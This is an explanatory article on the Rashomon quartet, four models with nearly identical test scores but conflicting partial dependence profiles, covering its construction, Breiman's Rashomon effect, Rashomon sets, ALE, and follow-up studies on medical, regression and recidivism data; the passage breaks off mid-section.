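# The Rashomon quartet: Przemysław Biecek and colleagues on why performance metrics are not enough

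## Background: how different models can have the same error

The Rashomon quartet is a set of four models, fitted to one simulated dataset, that predict new data almost equally well but relate the inputs to the outcome in visibly different ways. The four are a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs), a decision tree (a sequence of yes/no questions about the inputs), a random forest (an average over many such trees) and a neural network (layers of simple units whose connection weights are set during training). In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) use the quartet to argue that a score for predictive accuracy cannot show what a model has learned, and that analysts should plot and compare their models before drawing conclusions from any one of them.

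Przemysław Biecek, who works at the University of Warsaw and the Warsaw University of Technology, posted the first version as a preprint in February 2023 with Hubert Baniecki and Mateusz Krzyziński. Dianne Cook, a statistician known for her work on data visualization, had joined them by the second version, later that year. They revised the paper in April 2024, and the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* published it that May. The title changed slightly between versions, so older citations refer to "the story of Rashomon's quartet".

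### What the scores measure

A model can fit the data it learned from very closely and still predict badly, because it may have memorized accidents of that sample. Analysts therefore split their data. They fit the model on a training set and score it on a test set, which they hold back until the model is finished. A performance metric is a single number for how well the predictions match those held-back outcomes. *Model Performance Measures*, a chapter of the textbook that Biecek wrote with Tomasz Burzykowski, gives the standard ones for a numerical outcome. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases with predictors $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the mean squared error is

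$$\mathrm{MSE}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the outcome. The third metric, R², compares the model with a baseline $f_0$ that predicts the average outcome for everybody:

$$R^2(f) = 1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(f)}{\mathrm{MSE}(f_0)} .$$

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model no better than the baseline. Values in between give the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. On a fixed test set, RMSE and R² both follow from the MSE, so two models that tie on one of these metrics tie on all three. The quartet's models match on R², so their matching RMSE is not a separate coincidence.

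Different models can have the same MSE because the formula averages the squared errors across test cases. With four test cases, a model that misses the first by 2 and gets the other three exactly right has an MSE of 4/4 = 1. A model that misses every case by 1 has the same MSE. The average doesn't show which cases the errors came from. A held-out test set protects against memorization, but different models can still have the same MSE on it.

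### Anscombe's datasets and Breiman's equations

Statisticians have known a version of this problem since 1973, when Francis Anscombe published four small datasets of eleven (x, y) pairs each. In all four, x has mean 9 and variance 11, y has mean 7.50 and variance of about 4.125, the correlation is 0.816, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x with an R² of 0.67. Scatter plots make the differences obvious. One dataset is a noisy line and another is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie close to a line, but a single outlier shifts the fitted line away from them. In the last, ten points share the same x, and the slope depends entirely on the eleventh, which is far to the right. Anscombe was writing against the belief, which Scientific American quotes, that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough".

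Anscombe's four datasets share one fitted line. Biecek and his co-authors did the reverse and fitted four models to one dataset. *All models are wrong, so which ones are useful?*, Biecek's popular article from 2023, presents the quartet as the answer to whether Anscombe's result has an opposite. Plotting the data shows which of Anscombe's four situations is the real one, but it cannot separate four models of the same data, so the analyst has to plot the models. Even then the plots show only that the models disagree, and Biecek concedes that it is hard to determine which description is accurate. D'Agostino McGowan (2023) collected both quartets, with several similar teaching examples, in *quartets*, a package for the programming language R.

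The name comes from Leo Breiman, the Berkeley statistician who helped to develop decision trees and random forests. In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four people give incompatible accounts of the same violent incident. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different equations, within one class of functions, that all come close to the minimum error. His example is a search for the best linear regression on five variables out of a possible 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five (142,506, to be exact). An analyst normally keeps the choice with the lowest error, but many others usually come within 1% of it. Breiman asks the reader to suppose that these are three of them:

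- $y = 2.1 + 3.8x_3 - 0.6x_8 + 83.2x_{12} - 2.1x_{17} + 3.2x_{27}$
- $y = -8.9 + 4.6x_5 + 0.01x_6 + 12.0x_{15} + 17.5x_{21} + 0.2x_{22}$
- $y = -76.7 + 9.3x_2 + 22.0x_7 - 13.2x_8 + 3.4x_{11} + 7.2x_{28}$

Only $x_8$ appears in more than one equation, and its weight in the last is 22 times its weight in the first. A researcher who wanted to know which variables matter would get three nearly unrelated answers, and a 1% difference in error is a poor reason to prefer one over the others.

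The equations are an illustration and don't come from a dataset, but Breiman had seen the same effect in practice. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data and refitted a decision tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He criticized the habit of fitting one model, checking that it fits, and then reading its coefficients as facts about nature, because two statisticians could both do this competently and reach opposite conclusions. His remedy was to average over many competing models.

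In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reports that for a wide variety of datasets, many very different models perform similarly. She attributes this largely to noise. When the same inputs can occur with different outcomes, no model can predict perfectly, and many have about the same error. She expects the effect to be weaker when the inputs determine the answer, as in recognizing a chair in a photograph.

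### The Rashomon set

"About the same error" needs a definition before anyone can count or search the models it covers. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, supply one. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models under consideration, $L(f,Z)$ the loss (for instance the squared error) of model $f$ on a random case $Z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the whole population. Choose a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The Rashomon set is then

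$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z)\le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z)+\varepsilon\}.$$

The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than $\varepsilon$. Fisher and colleagues think of these as the models that different analysts might have reached through different but defensible choices about measuring, cleaning and modeling the data. Since nobody observes the whole population, in practice they use the average loss in the sample instead of the expected loss.

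Other papers choose the reference point differently. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) measures the tolerance from the lowest loss attainable in the class, and also gives an "anchored" version with an absolute cutoff and no reference model. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) measures it from the best of the models the analyst has trained. Breiman's 1% is a relative tolerance, equivalent to setting $\varepsilon$ to one hundredth of the lowest error. The choice hardly matters for the quartet. The four RMSEs differ by about 0.0002, so any tolerance an analyst would use in practice admits all four models.

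Whether a model belongs to a Rashomon set depends only on its error, so a large set may contain little disagreement. A thousand copies of one regression, each with a coefficient changed in the sixth decimal place, would all belong. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* treats the share of trained models that fall inside the set as a sign of how diverse the good models are, but that share would also be high for these near-copies. To find out whether the models differ in ways that matter, an analyst has to examine how each one uses its inputs.

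### Partial dependence

The quartet's authors do this mainly with partial dependence profiles, a technique that Jerome Friedman introduced and that works for any kind of model. A profile shows a model's average prediction as one predictor takes each value in turn while the other predictors keep their observed values. With $N$ observations of $p$ predictors, the profile of predictor $s$ at the value $t$ is

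$$PD_s(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,s-1},\,t,\,x_{i,s+1},\dots,x_{i,p}).$$

Suppose a model multiplies its two predictors, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and the data have three rows: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The profile of $x_1$ at $t=1$ is the average prediction when $x_1$ is set to 1 in every row and $x_2$ is left unchanged. The predictions are 1, 2 and 6, with an average of 3. At $t=3$ they are 3, 6 and 18, with an average of 9. The profile is a straight line that rises by 3 for each unit of $x_1$.

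The same three rows show two weaknesses of the profile. First, its slope of 3 is an average that matches no row. The prediction rises by 1 per unit of $x_1$ in the first row and by 6 in the last. Had the values of $x_2$ been −1, 0 and 1, the profile would have been flat, even though the model's predictions depend on $x_1$. Second, the calculation uses predictions for cases such as (3, 1), which combine a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, although the two rise together in the data. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, another chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, warns that the profiles can mislead when predictors are correlated, and the quartet's predictors are strongly correlated.

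Used with that caution, profiles can show why two models have nearly the same error. The textbook uses a simulated dataset of apartment prices, on which a linear regression has a test RMSE of 283.1 and a random forest one of 283.0. *Partial-dependence Profiles* plots both kinds of model for these apartments. The forest's profile for construction year is U-shaped, with the highest prices for very old and very new buildings. This matches the simulation, which made buildings put up quickly after the Second World War cheaper, and a straight line cannot reproduce it. The forest does worse on floor area, where it seems to understate the effect on price. Each model misses something that the other captures, but RMSE measures only the overall size of a model's errors, not their source.

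### The Rashomon couple

An apartment dataset gives two scores that are close. Biecek and colleagues also constructed a pair of models whose errors are exactly equal, which they call the Rashomon couple, and the whole case can be worked out by hand. It has a single predictor $x$, spread uniformly over the interval from −1 to 1, and no noise. The outcome is

$$y=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,|x|^{\theta},\qquad \theta=\frac{\sqrt3-1}{2}\approx 0.37,$$

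a curve that climbs steeply through zero and flattens toward 1 on the right and −1 on the left. One model is a line through the origin, $b_1x$. The other is a decision tree with a single split at zero, which predicts $b_0$ for positive $x$ and $-b_0$ for negative $x$. Each has one coefficient to fit.

The left half of the picture mirrors the right half, so it is enough to average over $x$ from 0 to 1, where $y=x^\theta$. The average of $y^2$ is $1/(2\theta+1)$. Minimizing the squared error of the line gives

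$$b_1=\frac{\int_0^1 x^{\theta+1}dx}{\int_0^1 x^2dx}=\frac{3}{\theta+2},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{line}}=\frac{1}{2\theta+1}-\frac{3}{(\theta+2)^2}.$$

The best height for the step is simply the average of $y$ on the right-hand side:

$$b_0=\int_0^1 x^{\theta}dx=\frac{1}{\theta+1},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{2\theta+1}-\frac{1}{(\theta+1)^2}.$$

The two errors are equal when $\theta+2=\sqrt3\,(\theta+1)$, which gives the exponent $\theta=(\sqrt3-1)/2$. The line then has slope $6/(\sqrt3+3)\approx1.27$ and the step has height $2/(\sqrt3+1)\approx0.73$. Both subtracted terms become $4-2\sqrt3\approx0.536$, and $1/(2\theta+1)$ becomes $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$, so both models have an MSE of $7/\sqrt3-4\approx0.041$. Since the outcome averages zero, its variance is also 0.577, and both models have an R² of about 0.93.

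By the usual standards those are two excellent models. Their predictions look like this:

| $x$ | True value | Line | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.73 |

Just to the right of zero, the line predicts almost 0 and the step predicts 0.73. At $x=1$, the line is too high by 0.27 and the step is too low by the same amount. For positive $x$, their predictions match only near $x=0.58$, where both are too low. With one predictor, there are no other variables to average over, so each model's partial dependence profile is its own graph, and the two profiles conflict. When $x$ goes from 0.2 to 0.4, the line rises by 0.25 and the step doesn't change, while the true rise is 0.16.

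Each model has an RMSE of 0.20 against the true curve, but the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two models' predictions is 0.38. Two models with this error could differ by at most 0.41, so these two differ by almost the maximum.

This proves that models with equal error can still be different, and the proof doesn't depend on sampling luck or rounding. It doesn't show how often such ties arise, because the authors chose the exponent to produce this one. At $\theta=1$ the true function is a straight line, so the line fits it perfectly, while the step has an MSE of 0.083. At $\theta=0$ the true function is a step, and the line's MSE is 0.25. The tie occurs at one value of $\theta$ in between. Noise of the kind Rudin describes can't be the cause, since the couple has none. The models tie because each is too simple for the curve, in its own way. An analyst who also tried powers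 of $x$ could find the true function and reduce the error to zero.

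## The simulated evidence: four models fitted to one dataset

Biecek and colleagues generated the quartet's data from an equation of their own, so anyone can compare what the models learned with the truth. Each case has three predictors and an outcome

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{3x_1+x_2}{5}\right)+\varepsilon .$$

Each predictor follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every pair of predictors has a correlation of 0.9. The third predictor, $x_3$, is not in the equation, so changing it alone would not change $y$. The dataset has 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. The noise $\varepsilon$ is also normal, and the dataset's documentation page, r-causal's *rashomon quartet*, writes it as N(0, 1/3). The 1/3 has to be the standard deviation, though many readers would take it for the variance. A variance of 1/3 would mean a standard deviation of 0.58, and no model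 could then reach an RMSE of 0.35.

The correlations matter more here than the sine. The equation implies that the quantity inside the sine has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$, 0.94 with $x_2$ and 0.92 with $x_3$. A model can therefore predict well from $x_1$ alone, and can also get useful predictions from $x_3$, which has no effect on the outcome.

### Scores and profiles

The four models have these test scores and partial dependence profiles:

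| Model | R² | RMSE | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.7287 | 0.3537 | rising steps | flat | flat |
| Linear model | 0.7290 | 0.3535 | rising line | rising line | slightly falling line |
| Neural network | 0.7290 | 0.3535 | rising curve | rising | rising overall, but not steadily |
| Random forest | 0.7287 | 0.3537 | rising | rising | rising |
| True equation | – | – | sine curve, flatter at the ends | gentle rise | flat |

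Biecek and colleagues ask the reader whether the effect of $x_1$ is linear (it is not), whether $x_2$ has a significant effect (it does), and whether the effect of $x_3$ is positive, negative or insignificant (it is insignificant). An analyst who trusted the plots of any one model would get at least one answer wrong and could not tell which from the scores.

The linear model is the easiest to inspect. *The Rashomon Quartet*, an online tutorial that refits the models to the original data, lists its coefficients as 0.485 for $x_1$, 0.143 for $x_2$ and −0.031 for $x_3$. When predictors are correlated, shifting weight from one to another can have little effect on a linear model's accuracy. Moving 0.1 of weight from $x_1$ to $x_3$ changes a prediction by $0.1(x_3-x_1)$. This is usually less than 0.05, because the two predictors are nearly equal, and it raises the lowest achievable RMSE by less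 than 1%. Coefficients on correlated predictors can therefore offset each other, and one can be negative without any negative effect in the data.

That seems to have happened to $x_3$. The best straight-line approximation to the equation gives the predictors weights of 0.44, 0.15 and exactly 0. The fitted −0.031 has a standard error of 0.030, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An analyst who read the regression table next to the plot wouldn't report a negative effect. The linear model and the tree differ less on $x_3$ than they appear to in their profiles.

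The tree's algorithm is greedy, meaning that at each branch it picks the predictor most closely associated with the outcome among the cases there and never revisits the choice. $x_1$ has the closest association, and after a few splits on it the other two predictors add little, so the published tree uses only $x_1$. The settings contributed to this, because Biecek and colleagues allowed the tree three levels of splits and let it split only groups of at least 250 cases, whereas the software's defaults are 20 cases and no limit on depth. With at most eight different predictions, the tree approximates the sine curve in flat steps and has hardly any splits left for $x_2$. The data do contain evidence of an effect of $x_2$, since its coefficient in the linear model is almost five standard errors from zero. Part of the disagreement about $x_2$ therefore comes from the restrictions on the tree, and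 a less restricted tree might have found the effect.

A random forest draws a few predictors at random for each split and chooses only among those. With three predictors, the software draws one by default, so $x_3$ is the only candidate at about a third of the splits. Because $x_3$ is strongly correlated with the other two, splitting on it still reduces the error. The forest therefore has similar profiles for all three predictors, even though $x_3$ has no effect of its own on the outcome.

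The neural network, with hidden layers of eight and four units, is flexible enough to follow the sine, and its profiles in *The Rashomon Quartet* come closest to the true curve. The same flexibility can cause errors in the tails of a normal distribution, where there are so few cases that the errors have almost no effect on the MSE. Biecek and colleagues expected this from the design, and it is a likely reason for the uneven profile of $x_3$.

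### How the authors made the scores match

The tie is deliberate, and an appendix to the paper explains how the authors arrived at it. They started from a table of which patterns in data help or hurt which kind of model. Curvature raises the error of a linear model, for instance, and a network can follow a smooth curve better than a tree can. Their early datasets produced models that behaved too much alike. To pull them apart, they made the predictors correlated and applied the curve to a weighted sum of two of them:

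$$y=\sin\bigl(\theta_1(x_1+\theta_2x_2)\bigr)+\varepsilon ,$$

with a third parameter, $\theta_3$, for the correlation. A larger $\theta_1$ puts more cases on the bends of the sine, where a straight line fits badly. The authors searched by hand for round values that would even out the scores, and it took a few dozen tries to match the MSEs to the second decimal place. The published equation has $\theta_1=0.6$, $\theta_2=1/3$ and $\theta_3=0.9$. They then went through about a thousand random seeds for the training data until the scores agreed in the third decimal and nearly in the fourth. They did not tune the test set, which they considered large enough for a stable estimate.

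Like the Rashomon couple, this case was chosen on purpose. It still proves that different models can tie, but it doesn't show how often they do. If anything, the search suggests that rough ties are easy to produce once the equation is right and that exact ties are rare.

The match in the fourth decimal is also fragile. A test set of 1,000 cases determines an RMSE of 0.35 only to within about 0.008 (one standard error), which is forty times the largest gap between the models. The differences between the models vary less than that, because the models make similar errors on the same cases, but a new test set would still typically separate them by a few thousandths. A rerun on the original test set also separated them. *The Rashomon Quartet* reports an RMSE of 0.352 for the network and 0.354 for the other three, probably because forests and networks depend on random draws during training. This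 matters little, since few analysts would choose a model for a gap of 0.002.

### How far the four models are from the truth

The equation also sets a limit on how well any model could do. The figures below are a calculation from the equation and not results from the paper. A model that had learned the true function perfectly would still miss each outcome by the noise, so its RMSE would be 1/3. For R², write $u$ for the quantity inside the sine. Its variance is

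$$s^2=\frac{9+1+2\cdot3\cdot0.9}{25}=0.616,$$

and the sine of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ has variance $(1-e^{-2s^2})/2$, here 0.354. The noise adds 1/9, or 0.111, so the highest R² to expect is

$$\frac{0.354}{0.354+0.111}\approx 0.76 .$$

All four models have an RMSE about 6% above the minimum and an MSE about 12% above it. The true gap is probably a little wider. With unlimited test cases, the best straight-line model would have an RMSE of 0.364, so the published 0.3535 suggests that this test set was slightly easy.

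Whether the four models count as "equally good" therefore depends on the reference model and the tolerance. All four are in the Rashomon set if the reference is the best of them, but none is if the reference is the true function and the tolerance is Breiman's 1%.

The quartet's four models can fairly be called middling, each falling short in its own way as in the Rashomon couple, but better models would not necessarily agree. The best possible prediction from $x_1$ alone, which is very nearly $\sin(0.78x_1)$, would have an RMSE of 0.341, only 2% above the minimum and lower than that of any model in the quartet. Yet its profile for $x_2$ is completely flat, while the true function rises with $x_2$. An analyst who had both this model and the true function, each better than all four published models, still could not tell from their scores whether $x_2$ matters.

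### Partial dependence with correlated predictors

The plots have a separate problem. When predictors are correlated, partial dependence averages in predictions for unrealistic combinations of inputs, and in the quartet these are extreme. The profile of $x_3$ at the value 2 includes predictions for rows where $x_1=-2$, but among real cases with $x_1=-2$, $x_3$ averages −1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the value 2 is almost nine standard deviations away. Only about one row in ten has an $x_1$ for which $x_3=2$ is within two standard deviations of its expected value. The rest of the average comes from combinations that are rare or never occur, and neither the training data nor the test score constrains what a model predicts for those.

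Flexible models can go badly wrong there. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, generated two closely correlated predictors and an outcome equal to $x_1+x_2^2$ plus a little noise. He trained a neural network on 200 cases and repeated this 50 times with new data. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated R² of around 0.97, but he judged many of their partial dependence profiles too inaccurate to be of much use. So profiles can conflict even when every model is close to the truth on the cases that occur.

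This objection does not apply to all of the quartet's disagreements. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that a linear model's profile is always a line whose slope is the coefficient, however strongly the predictors correlate. A tree that never splits on $x_2$ has a flat profile for $x_2$, so the conflict between the linear model and the tree over $x_2$ is real. The profiles of the forest and the network are more doubtful. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on an outcome that depended only on $x_1$, with an irrelevant $x_2$ correlated with it at 0.9. The forests' predictions correctly followed $x_1$ near the data but also varied with $x_2$ away from it, because individual trees filled the empty corners with averages from one end of the data or the other. Networks trained on the same problem disagreed more with one another the farther the inputs were from the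 data.

Biecek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to an alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley introduced. ALE divides a predictor's range into small intervals. Using only the cases in each interval, it averages how much the prediction changes from one end to the other, then adds up these averages from left to right. It therefore doesn't need a prediction for $x_3=2$ at $x_1=-2$.

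In a simulation for *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) used two normal predictors with the quartet's correlation of 0.9 and compared estimated curves with the true ones. For a well-tuned boosted-tree model trained on up to 1,250 cases, the partial dependence curve of $x_1$ had a mean squared error of 0.28 to 0.30, while the ALE curve had an error of 0.02 to 0.05. With 10,000 cases, the partial dependence error was still about 0.18. A smooth additive model had a partial dependence error below 0.01 on the smaller datasets. How far a profile can be trusted therefore depends on the kind of model, which complicates the quartet's comparison of profiles across four kinds.

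ALE also has drawbacks. Heiß and colleagues found it more sensitive to small samples, because each interval contains only a few cases. It also measures something slightly different from partial dependence. For the quartet's true function, the partial dependence of $x_1$ reaches 0.91 at $x_1=2$ while the ALE curve reaches only 0.77, and both values are correct. In the data, cases with $x_1=2$ usually have $x_2$ near 1.8 as well, which puts them at the top of the sine, where a further increase in $x_1$ adds almost nothing. Partial dependence instead pairs $x_1=2$ with all values of $x_2$. In practice the choice may matter less than the simulations imply. The newsletter essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* reports that the two curves usually look similar even for correlated predictors.

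Biecek and colleagues also report bootstrap intervals, calculated from many random resamples of the data. These help to rule out sampling noise as the reason for a difference, but an error from extrapolation recurs in every resample. Their finding that the four models' residuals (their errors on individual test cases) are strongly correlated is more informative. This correlation follows from the ceiling calculation, since more than four-fifths of each model's squared error is noise that all four share. The models therefore give similar predictions on cases like those in the data, and the profiles exaggerate their disagreement there.

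### When one predictor changes alone

The best reply to the objection is that people often want to know about cases unlike those in the data. In the quartet's data, once $x_1$ is fixed, $x_2$ varies with a standard deviation of only 0.44. Variation of that size moves the outcome by at most about 0.09, against noise of 0.33, so leaving $x_2$ out barely affects the tree's test score. If an experiment or a new policy raised $x_2$ from 0 to 2 and kept $x_1$ at 0, the true outcome would rise by 0.39. The linear model predicts a rise of 0.29, and the tree predicts none, an error larger than the noise.

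For a question like that, the odd combinations in a partial dependence profile are the relevant ones. Joshua Loftus, a statistician at the London School of Economics, treats the profile as a special case of what he calls causal dependence plots, one that shows the direct effect of a predictor on a model's prediction when only that predictor changes. That effect matches the effect in the world only if the model's predictions are right for inputs absent from its training data. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ cannot change separately in reality, as with two readings of the same temperature, the question has no practical use.

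Experiments with decision-making systems support the reply. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies (rules for choosing actions) that behaved identically in their original environment but relied on different inputs. Their behavior diverged when the environment changed. Zuin (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, concludes that a held-out score is an unreliable estimate of risk once new data come from a different distribution.

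It matters how much the data change, though. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models close to the best remain so after a small shift in the inputs. The quartet's four models would therefore still perform about equally well under slow drift. Moving $x_3$ to 2 while $x_1$ stays at −2 is far outside the theorem's range.

*Rashomon Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring the two situations separately for models that sort cases into classes. One measure is how often two models agree on cases drawn from the real distribution, and the other is how often they agree when every part of the input space counts equally. These measures don't apply directly to the quartet, whose models predict numbers, but the models' strongly correlated residuals and conflicting profiles suggest that they agree closely on the real distribution and much less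 across the whole input space.

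## Evidence from real datasets

Biecek and colleagues needed a purpose-built equation and about a thousand random seeds to make four models tie in performance. Analysts don't tune real records this way, so near-ties have to arise on their own. In 2023 Biecek and Krzyziński, who both worked on the quartet, looked for near-ties in hospital data with a team that included researchers from three medical universities.

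### Survival predictions for 101 patients

In *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) studied 101 adults with hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and often fatal syndrome of extreme inflammation. Their models used 19 variables to predict whether a patient would be alive six months after diagnosis. Because the outcome is yes or no, the team scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

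The best model, a random forest, had a test AUC of 0.81. Five other forests and four gradient boosting models (sequences of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) scored above 0.77, and the team counted these as nearly equal to the best. None of the single decision trees scored above 0.77.

To compare the models, they introduced the Profile Disparity Index (PDI). It is the share of a variable's range over which two partial dependence profiles slope in different directions. For profiles $g_1$ and $g_2$ over a range from $a$ to $b$,

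$$\mathrm{PDI}(g_1,g_2)=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbf{1}\bigl[\operatorname{sgn} g_1'(z)\neq \operatorname{sgn} g_2'(z)\bigr]\,dz .$$

If one profile rises throughout and the other rises over the first three-quarters of the range and then falls, the PDI is 0.25. Because the index ignores steepness, it can exaggerate a difference. A stepped profile has zero slope almost everywhere, so it counts as different from a rising line even if the two nearly coincide. The quartet's tree and linear model therefore have a PDI close to 1 for $x_1$, although both profiles rise.

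The team then searched for the three most dissimilar models. They started with the best-scoring model, averaged its PDI with each of the others over all variables, and added the model with the highest average. They then repeated the comparison from the model just added. Every boosting model differed more from the best forest than any other forest did, and two boosting models were selected.

The three models' profiles differed most for platelet count and clotting time, with PDIs above 0.5. All three models predicted worse survival at platelet counts below 20 billion per liter, where bleeding can kill. Above that level the forest's profile soon went flat, while the boosting models' profiles kept changing. For clotting time, the boosting models predicted a 70–80% chance of survival at normal values and less than 60% once clotting took longer than about 40 seconds. Although the test scores slightly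 favored the forest, Kobylińska and colleagues thought the boosting models were better on clotting time, because slow clotting can lead to life-threatening bleeding.

With so few patients, an AUC gap of 0.04 is poor evidence that the forest is the better model. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.81 has a standard error of at least 0.04 even with all 101 patients in the test set, and of about 0.08 with 30. Scores from the same patients vary together, which makes the gap somewhat less noisy, but not enough to change that conclusion. The small sample also weakens the findings about profiles, which come from a single split into training and test data. Another split could move the drop at 40 seconds or remove it.

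The team repeated the search on four more medical datasets, using forests and boosting models scored by cross-validation (averaging over several splits). The PDIs between the three most dissimilar models were 0.31–0.42 for COVID, 0.13–0.37 for diabetes, 0.16–0.42 for liver disease and 0.16–0.19 for heart disease. On the diabetes data, the models' profiles for age and insulin differed notably. These PDIs come from the most extreme pairs the search found, and jagged tree-based profiles inflate the index, so typical pairs probably differ less.

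### Thirty-five regression datasets

Two years later, Mustafa Cavus, Jan van Rijn and Biecek ran a broader test in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, using 35 public regression datasets and software that trains and tunes models automatically. They set it to produce up to 20 models per dataset within six minutes. It returned between 2 and 22, sometimes exceeding the limit because it can add a few combined models. For each dataset, the Rashomon set contained every model with an RMSE at most 5% above the lowest. This threshold is much looser than the near-tie in the quartet, where 5% of the RMSE is almost ninety times the largest gap between the four models.

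Their method, the Rashomon partial dependence profile, averages the profiles of all models in the set. To show how much the average depends on which models are in the set, they drew models from it at random with replacement and averaged their profiles, many times over. The middle 95% of these averages forms an interval around the average profile. They then calculated coverage, the share of a predictor's values at which the best model's profile lies inside that interval.

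The set contained only the best model on six datasets, so there was nothing to compare. Coverage was below 70% on 15 of the other 29. The table shows six of those 29, with the average interval width as a share of the best model's RMSE, because the paper gives widths in each dataset's own units, which cannot be compared directly.

| Dataset | Models in the set | Coverage | Interval width ÷ RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
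| Forest fires | 21 of 22 | 14% | 5% |
| Wages | 13 of 14 | 64% | 9% |
| Health insurance | 17 of 19 | 78% | 11% |
| California housing | 6 of 13 | 27% | 19% |
| Energy efficiency | 4 of 22 | 84% | 85% |
| Cars | 2 of 22 | 100% | 26% |

*Beyond the Single-Best Model* uses forest fires as its example of disagreement. The best model's profile for temperature falls slightly while the average profile rises, so an analyst would get opposite answers from them about whether fires are larger on hot days. But the interval is only about 6 units wide, compared with an RMSE of 112.5. Temperature affects the predictions so little that a model can get the direction of its effect wrong and lose almost no accuracy. The paper's example of agreement is the effect of surface area on a building's energy use, where coverage is 90%. The interval for that effect averages 0.92 units, which is more than the best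 model's RMSE of 0.71. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to the size of a disagreement.

Low coverage isn't a sign that the best model is unusual, either. With four models, the interval almost always includes the two middle profiles and leaves out the highest and lowest, so a model picked at random would have a coverage of 50%. With 16 models and normally distributed profiles, its coverage would be a little over a third. By this estimate, a random model would have averaged slightly under 50% across the sets with four or more models, compared with 53% for the best models.

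### Does a larger Rashomon set mean more disagreement?

The paper also reports that coverage falls as the Rashomon ratio rises. This ratio is the share of trained models that are in the Rashomon set, and its rank correlation with coverage is −0.53 (95% confidence interval from −0.75 to −0.19). Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek take this to mean that larger sets contain more diverse explanations.

Part of the correlation is probably mechanical, because an interval for an average narrows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of models. With sixteen models, the interval is about half as wide as with four equally varied ones, so the best model falls outside it more often.

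Very small sets have the opposite problem. With two models, a quarter of the random draws contain only the first and a quarter only the second. The interval therefore stretches from one model's profile to the other's, and it always contains the best model's profile because the best model is one of the two. Sets of three give nearly the same result, because each model fills a whole draw 1 time in 27 (3.7%), more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. Eight of the 29 datasets had sets of two or three models, and their coverage was between 96% and 100%. Without those eight, the correlation in the published table shrinks to about −0.10.

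An extended version of the study, *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Varying the maximum number of models from 20 to 160 had no significant effect on the Rashomon ratio, but it changed both interval width and coverage. These two measures evidently depend on the number of models as well as their variety.

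The extended version adds 29 yes/no prediction tasks, and coverage was below 70% on 28 of them. The set included every model with an AUC within 5% of the best. On 11 datasets, every trained model qualified. On one of these, the best model had a perfect AUC, so a model with an AUC of 0.95 would have counted as its equal. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between good models and noticeably worse ones.

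None of the real datasets has a known true profile, so coverage cannot show whether the best model or the average is closer to the truth. The three researchers tested this with simulations, using three equations at three noise levels. The average profile was closer to the true one in all nine regression settings, with a median distance of 0.150 compared with 0.218 for the best model, though in one setting the difference was negligible (0.109 against 0.111). Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, but not errors they share. The paper also acknowledges that partial dependence has the same problem with correlated predictors here as in the quartet.

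### Near-equal models that mostly agree

Other groups have measured disagreement directly by counting how often models with nearly equal performance give different answers. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) did this for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Their data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each, and included whether the person returned to prison for a new offense within five years. They trained simple scoring systems on the earlier releases. Such a system adds up whole-number points and predicts a return to prison if the total exceeds a threshold. Singh and Castillo kept 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across demographic groups, and tested them on the 1,881 releases from 2019.

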